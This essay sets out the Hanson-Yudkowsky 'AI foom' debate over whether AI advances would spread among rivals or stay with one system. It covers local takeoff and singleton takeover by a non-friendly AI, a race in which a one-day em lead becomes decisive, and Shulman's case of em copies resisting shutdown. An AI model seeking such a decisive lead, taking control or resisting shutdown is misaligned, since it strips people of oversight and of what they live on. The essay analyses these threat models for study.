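# Would AI innovations spread and be traded, or stay with one AI and lead to conflict?

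## The question Hanson put to Yudkowsky

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated "AI foom" in a long exchange of blog posts. They argued over whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities so fast that it would leave the rest of the world behind. Part of the argument was about whether rivals would soon have the AI's discoveries too, and whether the AI would rather trade with everyone else or overpower them. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, guest contributions by Carl Shulman and James Miller, and a transcript of a live debate from 2011. When the book came out, Hanson was an associate professor at George Mason University who had trained in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research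 Institute in Berkeley, which published the book.

On 18 November 2008 Hanson wrote that he and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, that it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that some people should be thinking about how to make it "friendly". They disagreed most about how likely it was that a single AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson gave this less than a 1% chance, and he thought Yudkowsky gave it more than 10%.

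The debaters called this scenario "foom". A plainer name is local takeoff, in which one AI, or one small project, improves itself so fast that it outgrows the rest of the world. Most of the dispute is about whether growth would be local, because Hanson also expected it to be very fast. He guessed from the earlier jumps he counted (animal brains, humans, farming and industry) that the next one would bring a doubling time of a week to a month. But he expected a whole economy, with many owners and suppliers, to grow at that pace.

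Hanson also thought the first machine intelligences would probably be brain emulations, or "ems", which are working software copies of particular human brains that people can duplicate and speed up. Based on trends, he estimated that ems were two to six decades away, sooner than he expected anyone to write a human-level AI by hand. Yudkowsky thought hand-written AI was more likely to come first. This matters for whether innovations spread, because ems would all start from the same architecture (the basic design of a mind), while AIs from different teams might have very little in common internally.

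Yudkowsky uses "friendly" to describe an AI's goals. A non-friendly AI has goals that give no weight to human welfare, but it need not be hostile. One of his examples is an AI whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. Hanson at first used "unfriendly" for a competitor that came to dominate all the others. Yudkowsky corrected him, saying that a mind more powerful than any other can be quite friendly if it does not go around killing people or telling them what to do. Yudkowsky used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word "singleton" for a world with a single decision-maker at the highest level. A singleton can be good or bad, and examples include a superintelligence that alone possessed advanced nanotechnology and a world government with its own army.

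### UberTool and Engelbart

The first chapter of Hanson and Yudkowsky is an imaginary business plan, which Hanson posted on 12 November. Tools help people make other tools, and sometimes a set of tools improves in a loop, where A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. Such loops usually run out quickly. Hanson counted no more than three in human history that had been strong enough and lasted long enough to substantially change the growth rate of the world economy. His invented firm, UberTool, claims to have found a set of tools with an exceptionally strong loop. It may sell some minor patents, but it keeps its main improvements to itself and uses them to make its own toolmakers more productive, until its costs are so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked his readers to imagine they were venture capitalists and to say what would convince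 them that the firm had even a tiny chance.

The UberTool scenario is local takeoff with a company in place of the AI. Anyone who finds the company absurd but the AI plausible needs to explain the difference, and Hanson spent much of the debate asking Yudkowsky to do so.

Hanson's real-life test was Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer best known for inventing the mouse. In a 1962 paper Engelbart proposed using computers as a set of tools for building better tools. By 1968 his team could show a mouse, hypertext, e-mail and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. To Hanson these looked like ideal conditions for an UberTool, but the team did not come close to displacing anyone. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, and its tools do not seem to have made it radically productive even at improving those same tools. Hanson doubted that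 it would have made much difference if Engelbart had travelled forward in time and seen a demonstration of modern software, because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones. The small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users, which a secretive firm would not have.

This is a single, imperfect case. Engelbart never tried to hoard his inventions or get ahead of the rest of the world, so his team's fate is weak evidence about what it might have gained from secrecy.

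Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart would have failed as an UberTool, but for a different reason. Engelbart's tools could speed up typing and editing, but not the hidden mental work of having good ideas. If Engelbart overestimated the share of a writer's labour spent on typing and editing by a factor of ten, a promised 20% improvement shrinks to 2%. Dependence on outsiders reduces the gain further. A firm that creates only 1% of the progress it uses, and becomes 50% better at creating it, improves by half a percent overall, which is easily hidden by ordinary variation. Such a firm can keep a trade secret or sell it, but neither choice lets it get far ahead. Yudkowsky argued that this would change if the UberTool were itself a mind, able to take over more and more of the thinking that the rest of the world now does for it.

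Hanson's point about the community of toolmakers is nearly the same as Yudkowsky's point about the 1%. Both held that a project that depends on other people's progress cannot get far ahead of them. They disagreed about whether an AI could stop depending on that progress.

### The exchange of 23 November 2008

*Surprised by Brains* (Yudkowsky 2008) approaches the matter with a parable. Two observers have watched the universe up to the arrival of early humans but have never seen an intelligence. They argue about what these hominids might do now that they have language. The Believer expects brains to design complex machines within centuries. The Skeptic finds this ridiculous, since animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without doing anything of the sort. Part of the joke is that even the Believer is far too timid. His boldest guess is that in a billion years, when brains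 have evolved much further, they may design a machine of a thousand parts in as little as ten years.

Then the Skeptic asks why only the hominids should advance so quickly. He argues that chimpanzees share 95% of their genome, so they ought to be 95% as good at trading ideas. He also appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain by trade even if one of them is better at producing everything, to argue that hominids should trade with chimpanzees and other brainy animals. The Believer answers that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee will take more effort than anything the chimpanzee can offer in return is worth. He has several guesses but no settled answer about why a few million years of separate evolution should make such a large difference. Perhaps the gains from learning compound as a mind matures, or perhaps thought has a threshold, so that lacking a single part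 leaves a mind far less capable.

The parable is persuasive because readers already know how the story ended. When a commenter asked whether it was merely a surface analogy, Yudkowsky agreed that it was and added that if it proved anything, the debate would already be over. He meant it as a warning against dismissing an idea because it sounds absurd. That is a fair use of the parable, but it doesn't change how likely the idea is to be true.

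In reply to the chimpanzee example, Hanson wrote that a species boundary is a hard barrier to useful genetic information. Once the ancestors of humans had stumbled on the key changes to the brain, chimpanzees had no way to get them, and the changes could spread only as humans spread. Among humans, innovations also spread through imitation and talk. Differences of language, culture and technical standards slow this down, but enough leaks out to limit how far the first people with an innovation can pull ahead. So the gulf between humans and chimpanzees reflects how little could cross between them, and better brains need not always produce such a gulf. Hanson asked what barrier would keep future innovations from leaking as human ones have.

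Yudkowsky found the answer obvious. He expected rewrites of "brainware", his term for the design of the mind itself, to drive an intelligence explosion, with better hardware contributing less. He was shocked that Hanson thought ordinary ideas about productivity could apply here, as if a computer mouse were the same kind of thing as a larger prefrontal cortex. Even if AIs did trade such improvements with each other, which he thought unlikely, a human could not install an improved cortical algorithm. He added that humans could now move genes into chimpanzees if they chose, but only after gaining a very large technological lead.

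That argument is about humans, but Hanson had asked about barriers in general, and a barrier between AIs and people does not stop one AI from copying another. Hanson raised this case in his next comment under *Surprised by Brains*, telling Yudkowsky that it was the key point and that he was still waiting for a clear argument on it. He supposed a society like the present one, with one or more AIs and perhaps ems added, and asked "why would innovations discovered by a single AI not spread soon to the others". He also asked why a non-friendly AI with such innovations would not use them "to trade, instead of war".

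### Two questions in one

Hanson asked two questions in one sentence, and answering one does not settle the other. Whether innovations spread depends on leaks, imitation and how similar the AIs are. An AI's choice between trading and fighting depends on what it stands to gain from each, and on what others can do to it if it attacks.

Some of the words in Hanson's question need defining before anyone can answer it. "The others" assumes that other capable AIs exist. If the first one is alone, the question becomes how quickly rival developers can build something similar. "Soon" depends on the lag, which is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's earlier level. The lag might be a year or a day, and it is short or long only relative to the leader's rate of growth. Hanson saw this himself, and wrote a week later that his hardest doubt was about speed, because Yudkowsky's AI would grow so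 fast that the usual lead times and reaction times of competing teams would no longer matter.

They had the most trouble agreeing on the word "war". Yudkowsky objected that a winner-take-all contest need not involve any fighting, and that having the option to take over the world is different from using it. Hanson replied that when everything is at stake, it hardly matters whether the winner shoots the losers or lets them starve. In this sense, war includes any seizure of what others live on, even without a battle. Hanson also complained that Yudkowsky had not properly defined "unfriendly". If the word means an AI that believes it is in a total war, the definition already settles the second question, since such an AI would fight. The question remains open if the word means only that the AI gives human welfare no weight, because such an AI might still find trade worthwhile.

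Crossing the two questions gives four outcomes, and the contributors to Hanson and Yudkowsky described all of them.

| | The AI trades | The AI fights, or takes what others need |
|---|---|---|
| **Innovations spread** | Many AIs or ems at similar levels, dealing with each other under property rights. Hanson expects this. | Rivals keep pace with each other, but conflict follows or humans lose out. Shulman sees this danger in Hanson's em economy; Yudkowsky holds it in reserve in case AIs do share. |
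| **Innovations stay with the leader** | The leader keeps its methods secret and sells what it makes with them. Yudkowsky sees this as normal for firms that depend on others' progress; Shulman describes it as a stage on the way to takeoff. | One AI outgrows everyone and takes control. Yudkowsky expects this of a non-friendly AI. |

Shulman argued from Hanson's own picture that violence could break out even if the technology spread everywhere. With free copying, em wages fall to bare subsistence, and each new and more productive em drives older ones out of work. Suppose millions of copies of one programmer live on a company's servers, and a new programming language makes their skill worthless. They can no longer pay for the hardware they run on, so the law allows the company to shut them down. Shulman doubted that they would accept this peacefully, and thought that the owners of capital would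 probably lose it unless they had some reliable way of making ems obey. Yudkowsky's fallback position was that AIs that share every improvement among themselves might strike a bargain that leaves humans out.

In the remaining outcome, an AI keeps its secrets but sells its products. This is the easiest outcome to overlook, because Hanson's wording makes it sound as though an AI must either share what it knows or fight. Yudkowsky pointed out that many information companies keep their source code private and sell services or products. Shulman imagined a team with the first cost-effective ems doing the same by stealth. The team would sell the ems' work online through an existing company, without revealing where the work came from, and put the profits into making better and cheaper ems. Its customers would gain from every sale but learn nothing that would help them catch up.

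Hanson and Shulman disagreed about how long a leader would go on selling. Hanson objected that money from ems gives no special advantage in improving them, since anyone else with wealth can invest in the same research. Shulman answered that the advantage comes from the secret design. Until it gets out, only the leader can hire researchers who cost less than any human, so its research spending returns far more than anyone else's.

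## Hanson's case that innovations spread and rivals trade

The team Shulman imagined would stay ahead only while its design stayed secret. Hanson did not expect such secrets to last long, and he thought rivals would keep trading with each other much as firms do now. He based this view on a list he posted on 16 November 2008 of what determines how far one competitor can pull ahead of the rest.

### What makes a lead large or small

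Hanson started with the example of several firms competing to make the next generation of a lawnmower or a mobile phone. He asked how much better the best product would be than the average one, or the second best. The losing firms can try again if the gap is small, but may not get another chance if it is large.

Information leaks shrink the gap, because rivals copy whatever they can learn about the best design. Shared standards make leaks more useful, since a firm that builds its phones from similar parts can understand and use what it learns. Interdependence also shrinks the gap, because when a winner buys inputs from other firms, those firms gain too.

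Other conditions favour the leader. One is a "lumpy" design, whose quality depends on a few crucial choices, so a firm that gets them right can end up far ahead. When quality depends on thousands of small choices, every firm gets some right and some wrong, so their results are closer. Another is cumulative advantage, where past wins tend to help a competitor win again, which makes resources more unequal with each round.

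The list in Hanson and Yudkowsky has ten more entries:

| Factor | How it works | Likely effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal resources | Competitors with different means get different results | Widens it |
| Grabbing first | A resource costs much less to seize and defend than it is worth | Widens it |
| Number of competitors | The best of a large field is further above the average, but closer to the runner-up | Mixed |
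| Effort | Competitors work longer or spend more before anyone compares their results | Widens it |
| Legal barriers | The law stops competitors sharing standards, information or inputs | Widens it |
| Anti-trust | Society limits how much a few can win | Narrows it |
| Sharing deals | Competitors own stakes in each other, so they mind losing less and share more information | Mixed |
| Niches | Each competitor adapts to a different market and survives | Narrows it |
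| Sensitivity to quality | Buyers may care a great deal about small differences, or hardly at all | Depends on the buyers |
| Network effects | Users want the product that others use, whatever its quality | Widens it |

Yudkowsky agreed with every factor Hanson had listed and suggested more, many of which Hanson added. Yudkowsky cared most about two of his own. "Structure variance" is how much competitors differ in design, which makes their results vary and can cancel the benefit of shared standards. "Recursivity" is how quickly a competitor's output comes back to it as a new resource or a change in its own design. He thought these two and cumulative advantage explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Hanson was not sure he understood recursivity, and he saw no reason why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams of toolmakers.

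Yudkowsky also expected competitors to share more when they have the same values and expect gradual rewards. Engelbart could happily share the mouse with fellow scientists, but AI projects with different values, each hoping to be first to a great prize, would share less. The outcome would be more equal if competitors made binding agreements to divide the proceeds, if outsiders capped any one party's power, if competitors did not want to be on top, or if winners split into many different descendants. The outcome also depends on whether one party can keep a gain to itself. Many people can use one good design at once, but an AI that took over the internet's poorly defended computers could keep other AIs off them.

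Readers of Overcoming Bias, the blog where Hanson posted his list, pointed out some things he had missed. Key staff who change employers take their skill and experience with them, in addition to any information that leaks. Patents work against shared standards, and can extend a firm's lead by holding back its competitors without improving its own product.

Hanson then applied the list to history. The form of life that won on Earth seems to have wiped out every trace of any other, while the first farmers and the first industrialists gained much smaller advantages over their neighbours. He thought the main reason for the difference was that information had become leakier, partly because people shared more standards, and he took this as a good sign for the future. But the evidence is thin, because there have been very few such transitions, and in all the leaky ones humans were copying other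 humans with the same kind of brain. That is a good reason to expect leaks among ems, but a weaker one to expect them among AIs that have little in common.

### The cost of working alone

Engelbart's failure had already led Hanson to stress the thousands of small insights that come from a large community of toolmakers. On 27 November he developed this point by posting extracts from his 1999 essay *Dreams of Autarky*. Hanson thought that futurists expect far too much autarky, or self-sufficiency, because humans evolved in small tribes that made most of what they needed and have not accepted how much they now depend on strangers.

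One of his examples was the space colony that supplies almost all its own mass and energy. A self-sufficient colony under the sea or in Antarctica would be easier to build, and hardly anyone wants to build one. Another was the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler's vision of a single device that manufactures goods with atomic precision and handles its own quality control, waste and errors. Hanson saw local takeoff as the same mistake, because it assumes that progress in one field depends only on advances in that field, that a small group can keep producing those advances at will, and that the advances are enough for the group to take over the world. In the real economy, advances in each part of the world depend on advances in all the others.

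Hanson granted that small isolated groups are becoming more capable. But he argued that small groups that trade are also improving, and remain far ahead because they can draw on a worldwide division of labour. If he is right, a project that cuts itself off to protect its discoveries loses much of what it would have gained from others' discoveries.

Yudkowsky expected manufacturing to become steadily more automated, until some systems needed no human operators. Hanson agreed that automation would probably grow step by step, but said this need not mean more local production, since different groups could each automate one stage and ship the results to each other. Yudkowsky answered that sending information costs almost nothing and special-purpose hardware can do many tasks far faster, yet a typical computer does its hard calculations on its own processors instead of sending them to distant specialists.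 He admitted that this proved nothing, but wondered whether Hanson was just used to seeing goods move between specialised factories. Hanson replied that computing and manufacturing were both old enough to have adapted to present conditions, and asked whether anyone knew in which direction future conditions would push them. That is a fair reply, but it also weakens Hanson's own case, because if nobody knows the direction, we can't infer from the long growth of interdependence whether an AI project could manage alone.

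One of the essay's guesses has aged badly. Hanson suggested that software might collectively become much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to make a single module that could pass a Turing test by holding a typed conversation well enough to be mistaken for a human. Today's chatbots are single models that can converse about almost anything, and they arrived well before software as a whole had overtaken people.

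### Standards and accumulated content

Yudkowsky thought that AIs would have trouble sharing what they had learned even if they wanted to, because minds with different architectures would store it in incompatible forms. In a post of 6 December called "Shared AI Wins", Hanson replied that new technologies always come in a wide variety of styles, such as the steam-powered car or mail sent through pneumatic tubes, and that technologies that are still only imagined vary the most. He argued that once people build them and find out what works, popular designs gain from scale and from the number of other people using them, and competitors settle on small variations of an accepted approach. Those who stick with odd standards usually end up on the margins.

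Hanson was not surprised that the AI designs shown at conferences had little in common, because he thought academic researchers cared more about writing papers than building real systems, and so neglected compatibility. He thought commercial developers tried much harder to match standards and share code. He admired Cyc, a project to build a large shared store of common-sense knowledge for computers, for trying to correct this, but he was unsure whether its content would ever start a community of AIs that shared with each other.

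He also thought that AI would need a great deal of content, and that no loner could produce enough of it. He used "content" to mean the small modular features of a system, as opposed to its architecture. He called it "pure fantasy" to think that feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture would produce human-level intelligence. Cells, ecosystems and developed economies all need lots of good content as well as good structure.

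Yudkowsky asked about babies, who seem to learn from raw data. Hanson answered that genes already prepare a baby to expect certain sorts of patterns, and that parents then direct its attention to useful ones and tell it a lot. Yudkowsky pictured an AI learning in much the same way, though it would start with less built in and work out more for itself. Hanson agreed that developers should build in general rules of reasoning if they could, but he didn't think this would achieve much without large parts of what humanity has already learned.

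If many developers with real customers keep to common standards, and AIs improve mostly by adding content to what they already have, the whole AI sector might grow very fast, but it is hard to see how one project could leave the others far behind. For one to do so, architecture would have to matter much more than content, and someone would have to find many powerful architectural insights quickly. Hanson estimated that Yudkowsky's scenario needed a system's effectiveness to double about sixty times in roughly a week. Twenty insights that each doubled it would multiply effectiveness by about a million, but would supply only a third of the doublings needed. In AI research, Hanson saw many variations on a few recycled architectures, and systems with far too little content.

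Large language models, developed since, don't fully fit either side's view. They learn from huge amounts of fairly raw text fed into a general architecture, which is close to what Hanson called fantasy. But that text is a very large part of what humanity has written down, and Hanson was right that AIs would need to inherit something like that.

### A race to build ems

Hanson's case is strongest if ems come first, and he had reasons to expect that. He thought hand-written AI was many decades from success, because progress had been slow and most older AI researchers thought so too. Emulation needed better scans, better models of brain cells and cheaper computers, and he could make a reasonable guess about their progress by extending existing trends.

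Hanson described the race to emulate a brain in his post "Emulations Go Foom". While an attempt with a 1% chance of success costs a trillion dollars, no group able to spend that much is likely to believe in it. When the price falls below a billion, dozens of groups try. Most run out of money within a decade, and others learn from their failures what to avoid. Eventually one group produces an emulation that is clearly sane and cooperative, and the news attracts enormous investment in the race. Hanson could not imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so rivals could copy the successful method without changing much. He found it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead.

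The first ems would probably be very expensive, so the next task would be to make them cheaper. Hanson expected large savings at first and much harder ones later, mostly from many small improvements. As soon as ems cost much less than the wages of some profession, someone would start selling them, because the revenue would outweigh the risk of more leaks. Regulators and customers might then take months or years to accept the product. Success would also depend on suppliers, distributors and thousands of production details, so the first team to emulate a brain might not be the first to sell ems, and the first seller might not be the first to make them very cheap.

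Hanson expected huge inequality. The winners might make trillions and enrich their shareholders and neighbours, and a leading country might dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution. But he thought self-interest would discourage the rich and powerful from capricious destruction, as it always had. Improvements would keep spreading through leaks and imitation, and what ems had learned might become a shared pool of knowledge for everyone to build on. Later AIs might buy and sell parts of minds.

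Shulman disputed several steps of this argument. He said that organisations often keep technical secrets for at least a few months. His example was the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. It leaked to the Soviet Union because many of its scientists sympathised with communism, but it kept its secrets better from the Nazis. He added that an em project could choose a loyal expert and make millions of copies, who would all start with exactly the same aims. Hanson replied that he had never claimed that secrets don't exist, only that human projects leak far more to each other than early humans did to chimpanzees. He said that firms seeking profit would choose whom to scan by their sanity and earning power, and he doubted that the copies would cooperate well enough to hold a cartel together, since even twins fight.

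The answer about twins is weak, since Shulman also suggested testing copies for loyalty and regularly restoring them from saved versions. Shulman's best objection was to Hanson's assumption that profit-seeking firms would be in charge. He very much doubted that an American or Chinese president who understood what ems would do to wages and military power would leave them in private hands. A government project could give up the revenue that Hanson thought would tempt firms into selling early.

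The economist James Miller supported Hanson by arguing that investors will lend a follower all the money it needs if they expect it to profit eventually, even if the leader earns more from each dollar it spends. Shulman accepted this, provided that courts still enforce contracts and governments do not seize the firms. Hanson's whole case relies on the same condition, because competition can continue as usual only if ownership and contracts survive the arrival of ems.

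Even if Hanson was right about ems, ems might only postpone the scenario he argued against. Shulman asked what would stop a million ems, each running a thousand times faster than a person, from writing a superhuman AI within a month. Miller thought Hanson and Yudkowsky might not disagree if a long time separated the first ems from an intelligence explosion, because they would then be describing different periods.

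### Total war as a belief

In his exchange with Shulman over ems, Hanson complained that people were assuming a war and then finding reasons to fight it. He had set out this complaint on 29 November in "Total Tech Wars", where he argued that any new technology helps some people more than others, so anyone can describe it as a race or a conflict, and any conflict as a total war. People who believe that the other side wants total victory, that surrender is unacceptable and that every gain for one side is a loss for the other will refuse to cooperate and put everything into winning. They may grow quietly for years without fighting and build weapons only at the end.

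Hanson's main point was that the belief in a total war is self-fulfilling. If one substantial group thinks it is in a total war, the others are in one too, and they may have to respond in kind. He admitted that ems could trigger such a war. If scanning and brain models were ready well before computers became cheap enough, ems would displace human workers gradually as hardware costs fell. But if the last breakthrough in modelling came when computers already cost far less than human wages, one group could suddenly become enormously rich. If it believed it was in a total war, it might use its wealth to gain an overwhelming military advantage.

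But nothing about ems requires anyone to think this way. Hanson told Shulman that ems were nothing like nuclear weapons, which are good only for war. They would displace competitors by costing less, as most new technologies do. Most conflicts take place under systems of peace and property, where winners rarely use their gains to do others much harm. He wanted em firms to seek profits and let themselves depend on each other because they expected other firms to do the same. Developers who feared that one of them would win too much could swap shares or agree to share certain kinds of information. He added that governments have wasted a lot of money on technology races because they misjudge which ones they can win and overestimate the advantage of being first.

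A week later Hanson explained why he thought cooperation could work on this scale. He said large groups cooperate because they dislike risk, because they disagree mainly about who gets resources that fighting would destroy, and because they have institutions to enforce deals that benefit both sides. He also expected ems to spare humans, because killing them would threaten the institutions that kept peace among the ems.

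Yudkowsky objected that he had never used a phrase as inflammatory as "total tech war", and that Hanson had the cause wrong. He thought the technology itself would lead to a winner-take-all outcome, whatever people called it. This could happen without anyone making a special mistake, and he wasn't sure that even a special effort could prevent it. In his view, people's beliefs could decide the outcome only if sharing would keep everyone level but secrecy would let one party pull ahead. With AI, he thought, one further discovery could give a single party the option of taking over even after everyone had tried to share.

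Hanson answered that expectations alone can make anything look winner-take-all, so they are no evidence that AI is special. He said that anyone who thinks AI is far more winner-take-all than every earlier technology needs a very good additional argument, and that he had not yet heard one. He was right to ask for one, but his argument does not show that Yudkowsky was wrong. Although fear can start a war over a harmless technology, a dangerous one can still produce a single winner when nobody expected a fight.

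"Total Tech Wars" shows the harm a false alarm could do. If new AIs can't easily take over the world, a project that announces a plan for its AI to do so could provoke a serious conflict needlessly. Hanson accepted that failing to respond to a real threat would be harmful too. He said he would fight if he knew he was in a total war, and "might well" join Yudkowsky's coalition if Yudkowsky's assumptions were true.

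### What Hanson said later

Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the subject several times after 2008. In 2014 Hanson responded to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* with *I Still Don't Get Foom*. In 2017 Yudkowsky brought up AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, and Hanson replied in a post, asking what evidence the program gave about the complexity of a general AI.

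Hanson's book *The Age of Em* came out in 2016. He said on the podcast *The Jim Rutt Show* that he had wanted to prove that one could say a lot about a concrete future by working it out carefully. He said plainly that all human workers would lose their jobs to cheap ems. In 2008 he had expected ems to displace people at least gradually if computers were the last thing to become cheap enough.

That same year Hanson also proposed a three-year study of AI futures. He listed three kinds of AI that might reach human level first: emulations, software tools that accumulate fairly steadily, and the product of a dramatic breakthrough in the architecture of minds. The study would try to predict what would happen if the software tools got there first and power remained divided among many parties, which he called the multipolar scenario. He now treated ems as one of several ways to reach the competitive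 world he had described in 2008.

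## Yudkowsky's case that one AI pulls ahead and takes over

Hanson had asked for a very good argument that AI is more winner-take-all than earlier technologies. Yudkowsky argued that inventors have always depended on other people for most of the progress they use, and that an AI could stop depending on them. It would then keep the whole benefit of each improvement and could use it to find the next one. He also thought, for separate reasons, that rivals could not easily copy these improvements and that a non-friendly AI with a large enough lead would take control.

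### How much of its own progress a project makes

In Yudkowsky's Engelbart example, a firm that makes 1% of the progress it uses gains only 0.5% from a 50% improvement. By the same calculation, a group that makes half of the progress it uses would gain 25%, and a group that does all its own research and manufacturing would gain the full 50%.

Whether one gain leads to another matters even more. Yudkowsky borrowed the symbol *k* from nuclear physics, where it stands for the average number of new fissions that each fission sets off. A chain reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. He used it for the amount of further improvement that each improvement brings. One of his examples of a low *k* was an optimising compiler, a program that turns other programs into faster ones. Run on its own code, it may become 50% faster, but only once, because being faster doesn't make it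 any better at optimising programs. He also imagined a firm whose 50% gain in productivity leads to another 10% and then another 1%. Together these gains make the firm about 67% more productive, which is far too little to compete with an outside world that has a thousand times as many brains.

A group that depends on outsiders also has a lower *k*, because its improvements can only feed into work it does itself. Engelbart could write better software, but he had to buy chips and electricity, and tools he kept to himself couldn't improve the chips or cut the price of power. Yudkowsky didn't think it would have been enough for Engelbart to make his own chips and power, because computers did too little to help people invent better computers. He thought an AI that could do AI research would be different, and he expected the fastest growth to start once an AI could rewrite the standard AI textbook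 as well as its own code.

Hanson objected that a project working alone gives up everyone else's discoveries. Yudkowsky's case therefore needs a single AI to match the useful work of the whole outside world, and he argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that this would take less computing power than it seems. A crude estimate puts the computing power of all human brains at about 10<sup>26</sup> operations per second. But few people are scientists, and few scientists are working on the most important problem at any moment. They have to learn separately what others already know, they can share ideas only by talking and writing, and their brains can take at most about a hundred steps in sequence per second. Yudkowsky suspected, without giving a final figure, that a moderately well-funded project could buy as much effective computing power as civilisation applies to the problems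 that matter. This comparison covers only the thinking, and a project working alone would also have to supply its own equipment and materials.

### A lead of one day

Yudkowsky's post *Total Nano Domination*, of 27 November 2008, starts with molecular nanotechnology, a technology halfway between Engelbart's software and a self-improving AI. It would build things atom by atom. A nanotechnology factory could make solar cells for its own power and use ordinary matter as raw material, so its owners would need very little from the rest of the economy. If a hundred groups were trying to build robots that copy themselves, one might succeed a week before the others. The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas had calculated that some such robots could spread across the Earth in two days, so a week looks like plenty of time to take over.

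Yudkowsky then argued against his own example. Owning the robots wouldn't be enough to govern the world, because the owner would still need weapons or a means of surveillance, which take a great deal of design work. A machine might also make 25%, 90% or 99% of its own parts and still need one expensive chip from elsewhere, so countries would reach full self-copying gradually and at similar times. He was willing to believe that nanotechnology could arrive without anyone getting far ahead, mainly because design and debugging would still take huge numbers of engineers.

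Ems would remove that limit, since they could be the engineers. Yudkowsky imagined a world that already has nanotechnology, with several countries racing to emulate a brain. One team produces ems sane enough to do research, a day before the other teams, whose ems still have seizures and memory faults. Fast computers run the first team's ems at ten thousand times human speed, and these ems start by fixing their own remaining problems.

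At that speed, a one-day lead is worth about 27 years of work. But Yudkowsky expected the ems to get faster. After an hour, or about a year for the ems, they might have upgraded themselves to a hundred thousand times human speed. Another hour would give them more than ten years of work, and might bring them up to a million times human speed. If they improved no further, the remaining 22 hours would be worth about 2,500 years.

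The team could publish its method to let everyone else catch up, but then it would have to trust all its partners. One of them might secretly have found a way to run ems ten times as fast, and lack only ems that are sane enough to use. Once it had the published method, it would get ten years of research for every year the publishers got, and would soon have an overwhelming lead. One such cheat would be enough, and if there are twenty partners, each with an independent 95% chance of being honest, the chance that they all are is only about 36%. If the team kept its method secret, the cheat would still have working ems a day later, but the team could use that day to get too far ahead to catch. So even a team with no wish to rule anyone would have a reason to use its lead.

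In another of Yudkowsky's examples, every country starts at about the same level and has ems running at ten thousand times human speed. One country finds a way to make its ems think 50% faster, fifty minutes before the others do. Fifty minutes is nearly a year for the ems, and if they find two more improvements of the same size, they will think more than three times as fast as they did at the start. Yudkowsky compared this with news of a battery that is 50% better. Today such news doesn't affect the balance of power, because someone has to build a factory before anyone can use the battery. If nanotechnology could rebuild everything at once, a defence chief who heard the news might have five minutes before all the other side's weapons had the new battery.

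One reader of the post pointed out that a half-hour head start means little if intelligence has an upper limit, since the leader would only reach the limit half an hour early. Another replied that half an hour at the limit might be long enough to break into the rivals' computers. Someone else asked how much research time is spent thinking and how much is spent running simulations and physical experiments, which a faster mind still has to wait for. This is a serious problem for Yudkowsky's case, because if a tenth of the work can't go any faster, thinking ten thousand times faster makes the whole only about ten times faster, and a day's lead amounts to ten days of work instead of 27 years. Yudkowsky's ems would be slowed less by this than most researchers, because they are working on themselves and could run many of their experiments on the same fast computers.

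When Hanson asked, Yudkowsky said the one-day example didn't assume that the leading team could double its hardware in much less than a day. He guessed that a cubic metre of nanocomputers and a megawatt of power would be enough, so the important thing was how much hardware the team already had. He had also admitted that the lead would be worthless if ems arrived while computers were still slow, because the first ems might run at a hundredth of human speed and experience less than fifteen minutes in a day. So the example depends on whether fast computers or working ems come first, and Hanson made much the same point two days later in "Total Tech Wars".

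Yudkowsky wrote that he didn't really believe in this scenario, and that if such powerful computers existed, someone would probably use them to create a non-friendly AI by brute force. He used it to show that races become less stable as the competitors take over more of their own manufacturing and research. Such a world might still remain stable, as the world has with nuclear missiles, but it would need stronger stabilizing forces.

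### Why improvements would stay inside one AI

Yudkowsky thought AI would be more dangerous than nanotechnology because its improvements would feed back on themselves faster, and because there might already be much more computing power than anyone knew how to use. He also expected a few deep insights to matter more, which would leave larger gaps between projects. Finally, he expected AIs to have trouble exchanging what they had learned, a point he argued at length on 3 December in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", one of the posts in Hanson and Yudkowsky.

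Yudkowsky was arguing against a scenario he attributed to Hanson, though he warned that he might have misunderstood it. In this scenario, many specialised AIs are each better than people in their own field, but none can do everything, and they trade skills until the whole economy of AIs takes off together. Yudkowsky doubted that such specialists could exist. When a person does research in biology, many parts of the brain pass information to each other, and most of them are useful for other work too. He argued that an AI able to replace the biologist would need something similar, and could then learn other jobs. He compared an AI that could do only the biologist's job to a world economy that can make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. He allowed exceptions such as chess, which a computer can play well in a way quite unlike a person's. Today's chatbots support this part of his argument,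 since they can help with biology and also write software and translate.

Even if there were many AIs, they would struggle to exchange cognitive content (what they have learned) in the form they use. Yudkowsky pointed out that someone writing a chess program in 2008 could get a database of past games but not what another program had learned from them, so the new program had to learn from the games itself. Cheap computing makes it more likely that each AI will learn for itself, because relearning everything becomes less expensive.

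The difficulty exists even between two copies of the same program. Suppose both see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of an apple and builds further ideas on it, so they in effect think in different languages. They could start to build a common language by looking at the same apple and matching their concepts, but this takes work, and someone would have to design the language. This would be much harder for AIs with different architectures, and Yudkowsky found it hard to imagine any direct exchange between the designs he had seen at conferences. Hanson answered that commercial developers would settle on common standards.

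Yudkowsky thought that improvements to an AI's code would be just as hard to trade, because an AI can change its own code far more easily than it can adapt the change for another AI with completely different code. He accepted that a general idea, such as a better algorithm for a task that many minds perform, would be easier to share, and that a major one might be worth selling. But the buyer would have to understand what the algorithm was for and how to build it into its own design. An AI that could do this could already do AI research, and he expected AIs at that level to improve themselves explosively. He therefore expected the takeoff to have started by the time AIs could trade improvements.

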